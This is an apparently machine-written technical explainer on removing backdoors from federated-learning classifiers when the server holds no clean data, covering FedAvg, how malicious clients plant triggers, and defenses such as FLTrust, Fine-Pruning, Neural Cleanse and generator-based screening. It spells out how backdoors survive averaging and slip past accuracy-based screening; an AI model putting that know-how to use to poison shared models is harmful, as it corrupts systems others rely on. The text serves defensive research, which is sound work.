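# Removing backdoors from federated models when the server has no clean data

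## Federated training, backdoors and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organizations that own it. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data. A central server collects the trained copies, combines them into one shared model and sends that model out again for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google has since used the method to train next-word prediction and emoji suggestion for Android, and Apple has used it to train speech recognition for Siri. The paper also cites hospitals that train jointly on medical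 records and banks that train fraud detectors on payment data.

Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check what they trained on. A malicious client can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the attacker can trigger later. Most backdoor removal methods need clean examples of the task, and a federated server usually has none.

### One round of federated averaging

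The standard procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server holds a global model, which amounts to a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w_t$. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client *k* trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and sends back the result, a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages the local models parameter by parameter:

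$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

A client with twice as many examples gets twice the weight. Much of the security research instead gives every chosen client equal weight. *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), points out that a malicious client could otherwise overstate its number of examples to gain influence.

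There is no general reason to expect that averaging the parameters of two neural networks will produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the classifiers had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. Federated averaging depends on this shared starting point, which is $w_t$ in each round.

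Laboratory experiments use far fewer clients than some real deployments. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, simulates 100 clients and selects ten per round, which is a common setup. Daly and colleagues report that one Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, was trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each.

### Uneven client data

Clients rarely hold similar data; one person may photograph dogs and another receipts. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) and simulate it by splitting a public dataset among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter α makes the split more uneven. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explain that every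 client gets the same mix of classes as α approaches infinity and a single class as α approaches zero.

One study split CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 training images each. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 86.0% accuracy. When the data was split most unevenly, federated averaging reached 30.1%, and a version that carries over part of each earlier update reached 76.9%. According to Dao and colleagues, backdoor studies have used values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for α, which controls how uneven the split is, so two papers that report results on "non-IID data" may have tested different conditions.

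Uneven data across clients also makes an attacker harder to spot. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) reports that honest local models overfit their small datasets, drift away from the global model and score poorly on their own, and that only averaging evens out these differences. A server that looks for unusual local models will therefore find many that are unusual only because of their data.

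### How a few clients plant a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe an attacker that controls one or several clients, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker chooses these clients' data, how they train and what they send back, and can change all of this from round to round. It does not control the server's averaging or the honest clients. It wants a global model that stays accurate on ordinary inputs but assigns any input with a certain trigger to a target class it chooses. The trigger can be a pattern of added pixels or a natural feature. In one of their examples, a classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

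One network can hold both behaviors because a malicious client trains on ordinary, correctly labeled examples as well as triggered ones. A small calculation shows how the planted behavior can survive averaging. Suppose ten clients return models in a round and two of them are malicious. The test input is a photograph of a dog, the target class is "bird", and each model gives every class a raw score, or logit; the highest score wins. On the plain photograph all ten models give dog 4 and bird 1. With the trigger added, the eight honest models still give 4 and 1, because the pattern means nothing to them. The two backdoored models give dog 4 and bird 21. In a linear classifier, the score of the averaged model equals the average of the scores, so the global model's scores on the triggered photograph are:

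- bird: (8 × 1 + 2 × 21) / 10 = 5
- dog: (10 × 4) / 10 = 4

The global model classifies the dog as a bird. On the plain photograph, it still scores "dog" at 4 and "bird" at 1, so it answers correctly. If the backdoored models had scored "bird" at 11, the average would have been 3 and the backdoor would have failed in that round. They have to score it above 16 for the backdoor to work.

Deep networks are not linear, so the sum is only a rough guide. But the number of malicious clients does matter in practice. When Lian and colleagues raised it from one to four, or in some runs to fourteen, the attack grew stronger in every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the setting. Having two malicious clients in a round of ten is not unusual. If ten clients out of 100 are malicious and the server draws ten at random, about one round in four includes two or more of them,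 and about one round in three includes none.

### Two measurements, one of them out of the defender's reach

Researchers judge an attack or a defense by two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. For example, if a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the global model classifies 900 correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If the target class is "bird", the ASR is measured by adding the trigger to the 900 images that do not show birds. If the model labels 810 of them "bird", the ASR is 90%. Including the bird images could inflate the ASR by up to ten percentage points, because the model may label them "bird" correctly even if the backdoor has no effect.

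A backdoored model passes an ordinary accuracy test because the test contains no triggered inputs. The defender cannot add any, since only the attacker knows the trigger. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) conclude in *BaFFLe* that a defender cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers can measure it in experiments because they control both the attack and the defense.

Even in laboratory experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) needs careful interpretation. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 for one attack that optimizes its trigger, before any malicious client had started poisoning. The trigger exploited features that the honest model had already learned, so a defense could remove everything the attacker planted and still leave much of that 60%.

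Their benchmark also gives a sense of what happens if the server does nothing. With 10% of clients malicious, α = 0.5 and plain averaging, a fixed pixel pattern reached an ASR of 58.2% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Two attacks with optimized triggers reached 96.9% and 100%. Further honest training does not reliably remove the backdoor. After the malicious clients stopped, the fixed pattern's ASR stayed above 50% for 263 more rounds on CIFAR-10 but only 48 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

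### Why the server has no clean data

A clean validation set, meaning a few hundred trusted, labeled examples from the task, would help the server a great deal. Privacy is the most obvious obstacle to collecting one. McMahan and colleagues had in mind every photo a person takes and everything they type on a phone, including passwords. Collecting samples of this data on the server would defeat the purpose of federated learning. Dao and colleagues say that defenses which assume clean data on the server contradict federated learning's core privacy guarantees, and their benchmark excludes such data. Regulation can also keep the server from collecting data. In *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, recommends federated learning particularly where sensitive data or legal requirements make it impractical to gather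 everything in one place.

For some tasks, the right data exists only on the clients. People write differently in chat messages than in Wikipedia articles, and the pictures on a phone differ from typical Flickr photos. McMahan and colleagues say one mark of a good federated problem is that training on the clients' data has a clear advantage over training on the data available in a data center. The labels also come from what users do, such as the next word they type or the photo they delete.

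An operator who assembles a validation set from public sources may end up with one that misrepresents the task. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that FLTrust, a defense that compares client updates with the server's own dataset, performed poorly when that dataset's distribution differed from the clients'.

### Does the server see each local model, or only the sum?

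An operator planning a defense must first settle what the server can see. In the basic protocol, the server receives every local model and can test, compare or discard it before averaging. But each local model also reveals information about the data it was trained on. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a network that predicts the next word. Such a network commonly has, for each word in its vocabulary, at least one parameter that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who can see which parameters changed can tell which words the user typed. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cites numerous studies in which a server reconstructed clients' data from their individual updates.

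Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that closes this leak by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In the scheme of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B share the number 30, A and C share 12, B and C share 55. The server receives:

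- from A: 4 + 30 + 12 = 46
- from B: 7 − 30 + 55 = 32
- from C: 1 − 12 − 55 = −66, which wraps around to 34

Each value alone looks random. Their sum is 112, which wraps around to 12, the true total of 4, 7 and 1. The rest of the protocol handles phones that drop out halfway, because their masks would otherwise not cancel. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need for devices to stay online through several exchanges held back wider use.

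The masks hide malicious clients as well as honest ones. In the example of the dog and the bird, a server that happened to try the triggered photograph on each local model would find two bird scores of 21 and eight of 1. Under secure aggregation it would have only the combined model, with a bird score of 5. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that this makes the attack easier, since the server can neither notice an anomalous update nor trace it to a client. *SAFELearning* (2021) raises the same problem with the detection methods of its day, all of which needed the individual models in plaintext. Andreina and colleagues go further and write that keeping poisoned updates out is impossible without inspecting individual updates. They instead try to detect a backdoored global model by having clients test it on their own data and vote.

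Some systems let the server learn more than the sum of the clients' updates but less than each full update. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025), each client proves that the size of its update is within a set limit without revealing the update, and the server excludes clients whose proofs fail. This limits how much one client can change the global model, but a malicious client can still send any update within the limit, and the proof does not show whether a backdoor is present. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) evaluates only the aggregated model, using the losses that clients report on their own data.

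By September 2026 Google was running a production system for Gboard in which phones upload encrypted training examples instead of trained models. Training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor sealed off even from the machine's operator, who sees only the results of programs published in a public log. A malicious phone can still corrupt its examples, but it can no longer submit a doctored model. A screening step could in principle run inside the sealed program, though the operator would still have no examples to inspect or test with.

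### What can stand in for clean data

The operator's other decision concerns substitute data, meaning any inputs the server uses in place of a clean validation set. Without substitute data, the server has only the models' parameters. It can compare them, limit their size or remove some of them, and it can search for artificial inputs to which a model responds strongly. The server can also easily generate noise to use as substitute data. Every model produces an output for random pixels, and the server can compare those outputs, although no honest client trained on anything similar.

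Public unlabeled data is a closer match. It consists of real inputs of the right general kind, such as web photographs for a photo classifier, and the models themselves provide the labels. Such data is usually used for knowledge distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of one or more teacher models. Researchers disagree about how closely the public data must match the private data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that distillation would transfer knowledge unless both came from the same distribution, and they noted that the purpose of federated learning is to train on data that differs from what is public.

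Data from another task, such as street signs for an animal classifier, is easier to find. At least one detector, BackdoorIndicator, relies on such out-of-distribution inputs.

The server can also use generated samples. Clients can jointly train a generator, a model that produces new examples resembling their data. Its samples should match the real task most closely, but the clients have to do extra training, the generator may leak some private information, and malicious clients help train it. Alternatively, the server can prompt a large pretrained model for images or text by class name. This requires no work from the clients, but the pretrained model must be able to generate the classes, and it will generate a dog more reliably than a rare tumor.

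The server's view of the models and the data it has determine which of four procedures it can use. Screening tests the local models and drops suspicious ones. Trigger recovery, also called trigger inversion, uses optimization to search for an input pattern that makes the model assign many inputs to one class. Distillation trains a fresh student model, and repair alters the finished global model. An operator can use a procedure only if its entries are workable in both the row for the server's view of the models and the row for its data. The table shows only whether a procedure can run, and some that can run work badly.

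| The server's situation | Screening | Trigger recovery | Distillation | Repair of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees each local model | Yes | On local models or the global model | Local models as teachers | Yes |
| Sees only the sum | No | On the global model only | Global model as the only teacher | Yes |
| No data | By comparing parameters | Only with inputs built from the model itself | Only with inputs built from the models themselves | By changing parameters directly |
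| Noise, or data from another task | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the teachers' outputs on such inputs carry enough information | Yes, with labels from a model |
| Public unlabeled data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with labels from a model |
| Samples from a client-trained generator or a large pretrained model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with labels from the generator or a model |

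## What a server with a clean validation set can do

Some operators can collect clean examples despite these obstacles. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) cites Google, which had employees type on Gboard to produce clean data for its next-word model. The results a server can get with such data are the standard for judging every method that works without it.

FLTrust uses clean data during training to decide how much weight to give each client's update, so the server must see the individual updates. Two older procedures, Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, clean a finished model, so they could run even when secure aggregation hides those updates. The papers that introduced them address customers who get a model from an untrusted company and include no tests on federated models.

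### FLTrust: a reference update from 100 examples

The operator first collects a small clean validation set, which Cao and colleagues call a root dataset. In each round the server trains the current global model on it, as a client would on its own data, and obtains an update $g_0$, the list of changes to the parameters. Client *i* sends its own update $g_i$. The server measures how far the two point the same way with the cosine similarity $c_i$, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Negative values become zero, and the result is the client's trust score:

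$$TS_i = \max(0,\, c_i), \qquad c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}$$

The server then stretches or shrinks each client's update to the length of its own:

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$

Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and adds the average to the global model with a learning rate η:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, \frac{\sum_i TS_i\, \bar{g}_i}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

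Suppose a model has only two parameters and the server's own update is (5, 0). Clients A and B are honest, but client C is malicious. C's backdoor requires the second parameter to increase, so C has inflated its update to make sure that it does.

| Client | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | (4, 3) | 40% |
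| B, honest | (6, −8) | 10 | 0.6 | (3, −4) | 30% |
| C, malicious | (30, 40) | 50 | 0.6 | (3, 4) | 30% |

The weighted average is (3.4, 1.2). Plain averaging would have given (13.3, 11.7), so FLTrust cuts the change to the second parameter to about a tenth but does not remove it. If C had sent (−30, 40), its trust score would have been zero, but C's actual update agrees with the server's on the first parameter and gets the same score as honest client B's. Real backdoored clients tend to resemble C because they also train on the ordinary task.

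Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of the clients malicious. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 100% under plain averaging and 2% under FLTrust. Clean accuracy under FLTrust was 82%, against 84% for plain averaging with no attack. FLTrust kept the ASR at or below 3% on every dataset. But each malicious client had multiplied its update by the total number of clients, 100 on CIFAR-10, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that inflation. The paper also tests an adaptive attacker who knows FLTrust and optimizes against it. That attacker tries to ruin the model's accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about adaptive backdoor attacks.

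The root dataset is a useful reference but poor training data. On handwritten digits with uneven client data, a model trained only on the 100 root examples misclassified 21% of test images, against 5% for FLTrust. When Cao and colleagues also included the server's own update in the average with a full trust score of 1, the error rate under the adaptive attack rose to 94%.

### How many examples, and how representative

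Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on the digits task. A hundred examples were enough to bring the attack success rate close to zero, and larger sets helped only slightly.

The class balance of the root dataset matters more than its size. When a growing share of the root dataset was drawn from a single class, FLTrust remained effective on most of the datasets until that share reached about 40%. On CIFAR-10 at 60%, two of the untargeted attacks, which aim only to lower accuracy, raised the error rate to 63% and 68%. At 80%, the model was wrong nine times out of ten even with no attack, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Its ASR was 0%, but a low ASR doesn't show that a defense succeeded if the model no longer works.

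The skewed examples still came from the same pool of images as the clients' data. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an operator collects too many pictures of one class, but not when the operator collects a different kind of picture, such as studio photographs for a model that will be used on phone snapshots.

Cao and colleagues prove that the final model trained with FLTrust stays within a bounded distance of the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks, and that the server's root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution.

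### FLTrust in later tests

The published results date from 2020, and tests from 2026 are mixed. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, explain that the trust score can give little or no weight to an honest client whose unusual data makes its update point away from the server's. A malicious client whose update happens to agree with the root dataset gets more. They could not reproduce FLTrust's high accuracy on CIFAR-10. On wildlife photographs from three African reserves, an untargeted attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43%, and plain averaging did better both with and without an attack. Rassou and Gonzalez had limited computing power and trained for only 200 rounds on these photographs.

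Their remedy is to sort clients into groups with similar data and give each group its own root dataset. This requires more clean data. With ten groups and 100 root examples for each, their model reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits. When they split 100 examples among the groups, ten each, training slowed and accuracy was 79%.

FLTrust failed to stop a backdoor even with a much larger root dataset in *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026). They trained classifiers that recognize attacks in network traffic, with ten clients, up to two of them malicious, and at least 1,024 clean examples on the server. The backdoor made the classifiers label hostile traffic as benign. FLTrust's ASR was 86% at α = 0.1 and 98% or 99% at α = 0.3, 1 and 10, about the same as plain averaging except at α = 0.1, where client data was most uneven. Client data is nearly even at α = 10, so unevenness cannot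 explain the failure.

The strength of the trigger explains more of the variation in results. The trigger added a fixed amount to several input features. When that amount was 0.5, FLTrust reduced the ASR from 40% to 23%. When it was 2 or more, the ASR ended near 100% under every defense in the comparison. Results also depended on the dataset. On a different collection of traffic records, FLTrust reduced the ASR of a strong trigger from 99.9% to 58.6%, which would still leave a working backdoor in the operator's model.

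FLTrust did much better in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of models that recognize simple drawings. Ten clients with uneven data (α = 0.35) trained only the last layer of a network that was already 97.7% accurate, and the server held 1,000 clean drawings. With 30% of the clients malicious, FLTrust lowered the ASR from 21.9% to 1.8%, although it only slowed the backdoor's growth. This was an easier case because the ASR was low even without a defense.

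### Fine-Pruning: cutting neurons that clean inputs leave idle

FLTrust can only limit what enters the model in each round. If a backdoor has already built up, the server needs a way to take it out. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the observation that a backdoor often occupies neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean inputs through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
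2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a preset amount, which was four percentage points in their tests.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean examples, meaning train it a little further with a low learning rate.

Removing the first neurons changes nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs use them. Later removals weaken the backdoor, and the last ones begin to damage the main task. In the three models that Liu and colleagues attacked, the ASR collapsed after they removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A real defender cannot see when this happens, so they have to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

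The table gives the ASR after each treatment. The traffic-sign attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so it is harder to defeat.

| Model | No defense | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone often fails because training adjusts only the neurons that its inputs activate, and clean inputs don't activate the backdoor's neurons. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it and concentrates the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also use. On the face model, pruning against such an attacker lowered clean accuracy below 23% before the ASR fell. Fine-tuning can adjust those shared neurons, and Fine-Pruning, which prunes and then fine-tunes, reduced the ASR on that model to 0%. Fine-Pruning lowered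 clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points in these experiments.

Other models have less spare capacity. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) applied Fine-Pruning to their own traffic-sign classifier in *Neural Cleanse*, and its accuracy dropped rapidly. They looked for a way to target the backdoor directly.

### Neural Cleanse: searching for the trigger

Knowing the trigger helps a defender a great deal. Tusar and Sazid also built a defense that compares the client models' internal representations of the clean examples. It left an ASR of 49%. When they let the server add the attacker's real trigger to its clean examples and penalize any client model on which the trigger worked, the ASR dropped to 12%. Neural Cleanse tries to recover the trigger from the model itself, through trigger inversion.

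In a backdoored model, a small patch is enough to push any image into the target class. Pushing every image into some other class takes a much larger change. Wang and colleagues therefore search, for each class in turn, for the smallest patch that does the job. They describe a patch by a pattern Δ, which gives the color of each pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). Applying the patch to an image *x* gives

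$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. For a candidate target class $y_t$, the optimization problem over the clean images *X* is

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here *f* is the model and ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the model assigns the patched image to $y_t$. The term |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values and measures the size of the patch. During the search, Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ so that the patch keeps flipping more than 99% of the clean images to $y_t$.

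This produces one patch size per class, and the defender looks for one that is abnormally small. Suppose ten classes give the sizes 10, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 73. The median is 61. The median distance from it is 5.5, and multiplying by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 gives a spread of 8.2. The class with size 10 is 51 below the median, or 6.3 times the spread, while the next smallest is 1.1 times the spread below. Wang and colleagues use this multiple as a score and flag any small patch that scores above 2. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor in a face recognition model with 1,283 people.

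Training the model for one pass on 10% of the original training data, with the recovered patch added to a fifth of the images and the correct labels kept, taught it to ignore the patch. The ASR fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Training on the same clean images without the patch left the ASR above 93% in the four models whose backdoor came from poisoned training data.

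The recovered patch can differ from the attacker's. In one face model, the real trigger was a square covering 7% of the image, and the search returned a patch less than a tenth of that size in a different place. Retraining with this patch still worked, but when Wang and colleagues used it to choose neurons for removal, the real trigger still had an ASR of 87%. The search can also miss a backdoor. On traffic signs, the backdoor no longer stood out once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, or once the attacker had planted separate backdoors in more than eight of the 43 classes.

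Neural Cleanse also used far more clean data than FLTrust. Wang and colleagues ran the search on the full training set, though test images worked about as well. They retrained on 10% of the training data, which is 6,000 images for the digits task, and report that the amount made little difference. Results on federated models have been worse. At α = 0.5, *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean accuracy on traffic signs fell from 96% with no defense to 42% after Fine-Pruning and 37% after Neural Cleanse, while FLTrust left an average ASR of 55%.

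### The jobs that clean data does

These procedures use clean data for five purposes, some of which require correct labels while others need only realistic inputs.

| Job | Where it occurs | What the data must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reference direction and length for updates | FLTrust | Correct labels, and a mix of classes close to that of the whole task |
| Finding unused neurons | Fine-Pruning | Inputs that activate every neuron the real task needs; no labels |
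| Carrying the trigger search | Neural Cleanse | Inputs from outside the candidate target class; the defender supplies the target label |
| Restoring accuracy and overwriting the backdoor | Fine-tuning in Fine-Pruning, retraining in Neural Cleanse | Correct labels |
| Choosing thresholds | When to stop pruning; how strongly to shrink the patch | Correct labels to measure clean accuracy; inputs alone to count how many images flip |

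A server with only unlabeled photographs could still look for unused neurons or search for a trigger, but the choice of photographs would matter. For example, if they include no trucks, the neurons that respond only to trucks will look idle, and pruning will remove them along with the backdoor.

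## Screening client models with generated or unrelated inputs

A server that has no data from the task can still screen the local models before averaging, as long as secure aggregation does not hide them. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends out the global model and collects the local models, as in ordinary federated averaging.
2. It obtains a batch of inputs by generating them, drawing random noise or taking images from an unrelated dataset.
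3. It runs every local model on the batch and records the outputs or the activations inside the network.
4. It turns each model's record into a score.
5. It excludes the models whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold, which it usually computes from that round's scores.
6. It averages the remaining models into the new global model.

The choice of inputs mostly determines how much computation screening takes and how much privacy the clients lose, while the score determines whether screening can find a backdoor.

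### Where the inputs come from

Clients can help the server generate inputs without sending it their data. *FedGuard* (Chelli et al., 2023) has every client train a second network, a conditional variational autoencoder, on its own data. The first half of this network compresses an image into a short code, and the second half, the decoder, turns a code and a class label back into an image. Each client uploads its decoder along with its local model, and the server feeds random codes and labels into the decoders to get labeled images that resemble the clients' data.

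Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025), in *FL-CLEANER*, object that FedGuard requires a lot of computing from clients and works only if each one has enough data to train a generator, which is unlikely when their datasets differ in size and content. They also warn that a decoder can leak private information, such as whether a particular example was in the client's training data. Malicious clients upload decoders too, so some of the test images may come from the attacker. SCRUB-FL also has clients train generators, but uses the generated samples to repair the finished model.

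Wang, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FedFG*, try to reduce the privacy loss. Each client splits its model into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into class scores. The client keeps the extractor and uploads the classifier, along with a generator that imitates the extractor's output for each class, so the server can produce synthetic features but no synthetic images. When Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from what clients share, they got something close to noise, while plain federated averaging leaked recognizable pictures. They acknowledge that the generators require more computation and communication, which could be a problem with many clients, and they tested with only ten. The server also draws its test features from an average of all the clients' generators, including those of malicious clients.

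The server can spare the clients this work by training a generator itself. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, do this without any real images. Their generator *G* takes random numbers *z* and a class label *y* and produces an image. The server shows the image to the global model *f* that it sent out at the start of the round, and adjusts the generator until the global model assigns the image to class *y*:

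$$\min_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y}\Big[\ell\big(f(G(z \mid y)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The global model stays fixed, and the loss ℓ is small when its answer matches *y*. The resulting images may be unrecognizable to a person, because an image counts as a "dog" whenever the global model classifies it as one. A local model's accuracy on these images therefore measures how often it agrees with the previous global model.

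A large pretrained model can produce more realistic images. In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, to make 14,523 images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 20,475 images of 525 bird species. They asked for artistic variants, such as pictures with bold brushstrokes, because they found that these made malicious models easier to tell apart from benign ones. The server can generate the images in advance.

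Random noise takes almost no compute to generate. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) feeds 100 random inputs to each local model in every round. DeepSight, a detector from 2022, also uses random inputs and compares the local models' predictions on them. BackdoorIndicator and the competing method Coward instead use images from another task, but they first train the global model on them.

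### Accuracy on generated inputs catches damaged models

FedGuard and the filter of Zafar and colleagues score a local model mainly by its accuracy on the generated inputs. This works if an attacker has damaged the model, but a backdoored model behaves normally on any input without the trigger. Suppose that a server tests four local models on generated images, none of which contains the trigger:

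| Local model | Accuracy on generated images | ASR, which the server cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical data | 82% | 1% |
| Honest, unusual data | 64% | 1% |
| Damaged by wrong labels | 11% | 2% |
| Backdoored | 81% | 97% |

One common rule is to keep the models that score above the round's average. The average here is 59.5%, so the server drops the damaged model and keeps the backdoored one. If the damaged model is absent in the next round and the other scores stay the same, the average rises to 75.7%. The server then excludes the honest client with unusual data, which gives the backdoored model more weight in the aggregated model.

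The published tests do not show how often this happens, because none of them includes a backdoor. FedGuard's tests cover wrong labels, reversed updates, added noise and updates with a constant value. Wang and colleagues test FedFG against three attacks that lower the model's accuracy. Zafar and colleagues test four such attacks and acknowledge that a backdoor can evade detection by keeping accuracy high.

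Screening often works well against those other forms of poisoning. Chelli and colleagues report that FedGuard withstood attacks when up to 50% of 100 clients were malicious, a level at which the other defenses failed. Zafar and colleagues selected ten of 100 clients per round and tested data spread almost evenly across clients (α = 100). On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the clients malicious, their filter reached 87% or 88% accuracy under all four attacks. Plain averaging reached 60% when malicious clients used wrong labels and about 10%, no better than guessing, under the other three attacks.

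The filter was less reliable when client data was uneven. At α = 0.1, it reached 62% to 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three of the attacks, but 41% when malicious clients reversed their updates. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it ended at 10% with no attack, while plain averaging reached 85%. This is likely because models trained on only a few kinds of clothing do badly on test images of all ten, so the filter excludes them. Zafar and colleagues describe the filter as consistently accurate across levels of unevenness, but their Fashion-MNIST results contradict this.

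Even when data was spread almost evenly across clients and there were no attackers, keeping only the models with above-average scores rejected 40% of the honest updates on CIFAR-10. A fixed threshold rejected 97% of them and limited accuracy to 56%. Grouping the scores into two clusters and keeping the better one rejected 32%. Rejecting honest clients matters less when clients have similar data, but when data is uneven, a rejected client may be the only one with a certain class.

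The generator can also learn from a global model that is already bad. Wang and colleagues tested Zafar and colleagues' filter against an attack that steers the global model toward a chosen inaccurate model over many rounds. With 20% or 30% of clients malicious, the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 10% with this filter and 56% with FedFG, which uses generators from the clients.

FedFG adds a second score, which measures how far each classifier's outputs lie from everyone else's. For two classifiers that give the class probabilities *p* and *q* on the same synthetic features, the distance is

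$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big\|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\big\|_2$$

The distance between two classifiers' predictions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they are completely different. For example, it is 0.32 if one classifier gives two classes 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each. The server averages each client's distances to all the others and excludes clients whose average is more than three spreads above the median, using the same median-based spread as Neural Cleanse. It also excludes clients with very low accuracy. This second score does not depend on labels, but the synthetic features contain no trigger, so a backdoored classifier's predictions may still be close to those of honest ones. FedFG also failed in one of the tests in which the attack began in the first round, on unevenly distributed handwritten digits with 30% of the clients reversing their updates.

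### Looking for side effects of a backdoor

A backdoor may leave traces in a model's behavior even when the trigger is absent. Several screening methods look for such traces, and these are the ones researchers have tested on backdoors.

Alharbi and colleagues look at how certain each model is. If a model assigns an image the probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_K$ over *K* classes, its uncertainty is the entropy

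$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k \log P_k$$

With three classes, the confident prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11 and the uncertain one (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has 0.90. The server averages the entropy over all the generated images. The reasoning is that a malicious client trains for two goals at once, and the conflict between them makes its model less certain on ordinary inputs. In the experiments, backdoored models tended to have higher average entropy than honest ones.

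The server then ranks the clients by score and keeps those between the 30th and 70th percentiles. With 30 clients, it keeps the middle 12 and drops the nine highest and the nine lowest, even if none are malicious. This limits how many attackers it can exclude. The second and third columns of the table show which clients the server keeps if every backdoored model scores higher than every honest one. The last column gives the ASR that Alharbi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, for an attack that keeps adapting its trigger to the global model.

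| Malicious clients among 30 | Malicious clients kept | Honest clients kept | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (20%) | 0 | 12 | Below 20% |
| 12 (40%) | 3 | 9 | Up to 40% |
| 18 (60%) | 9 | 3 | About 60% |

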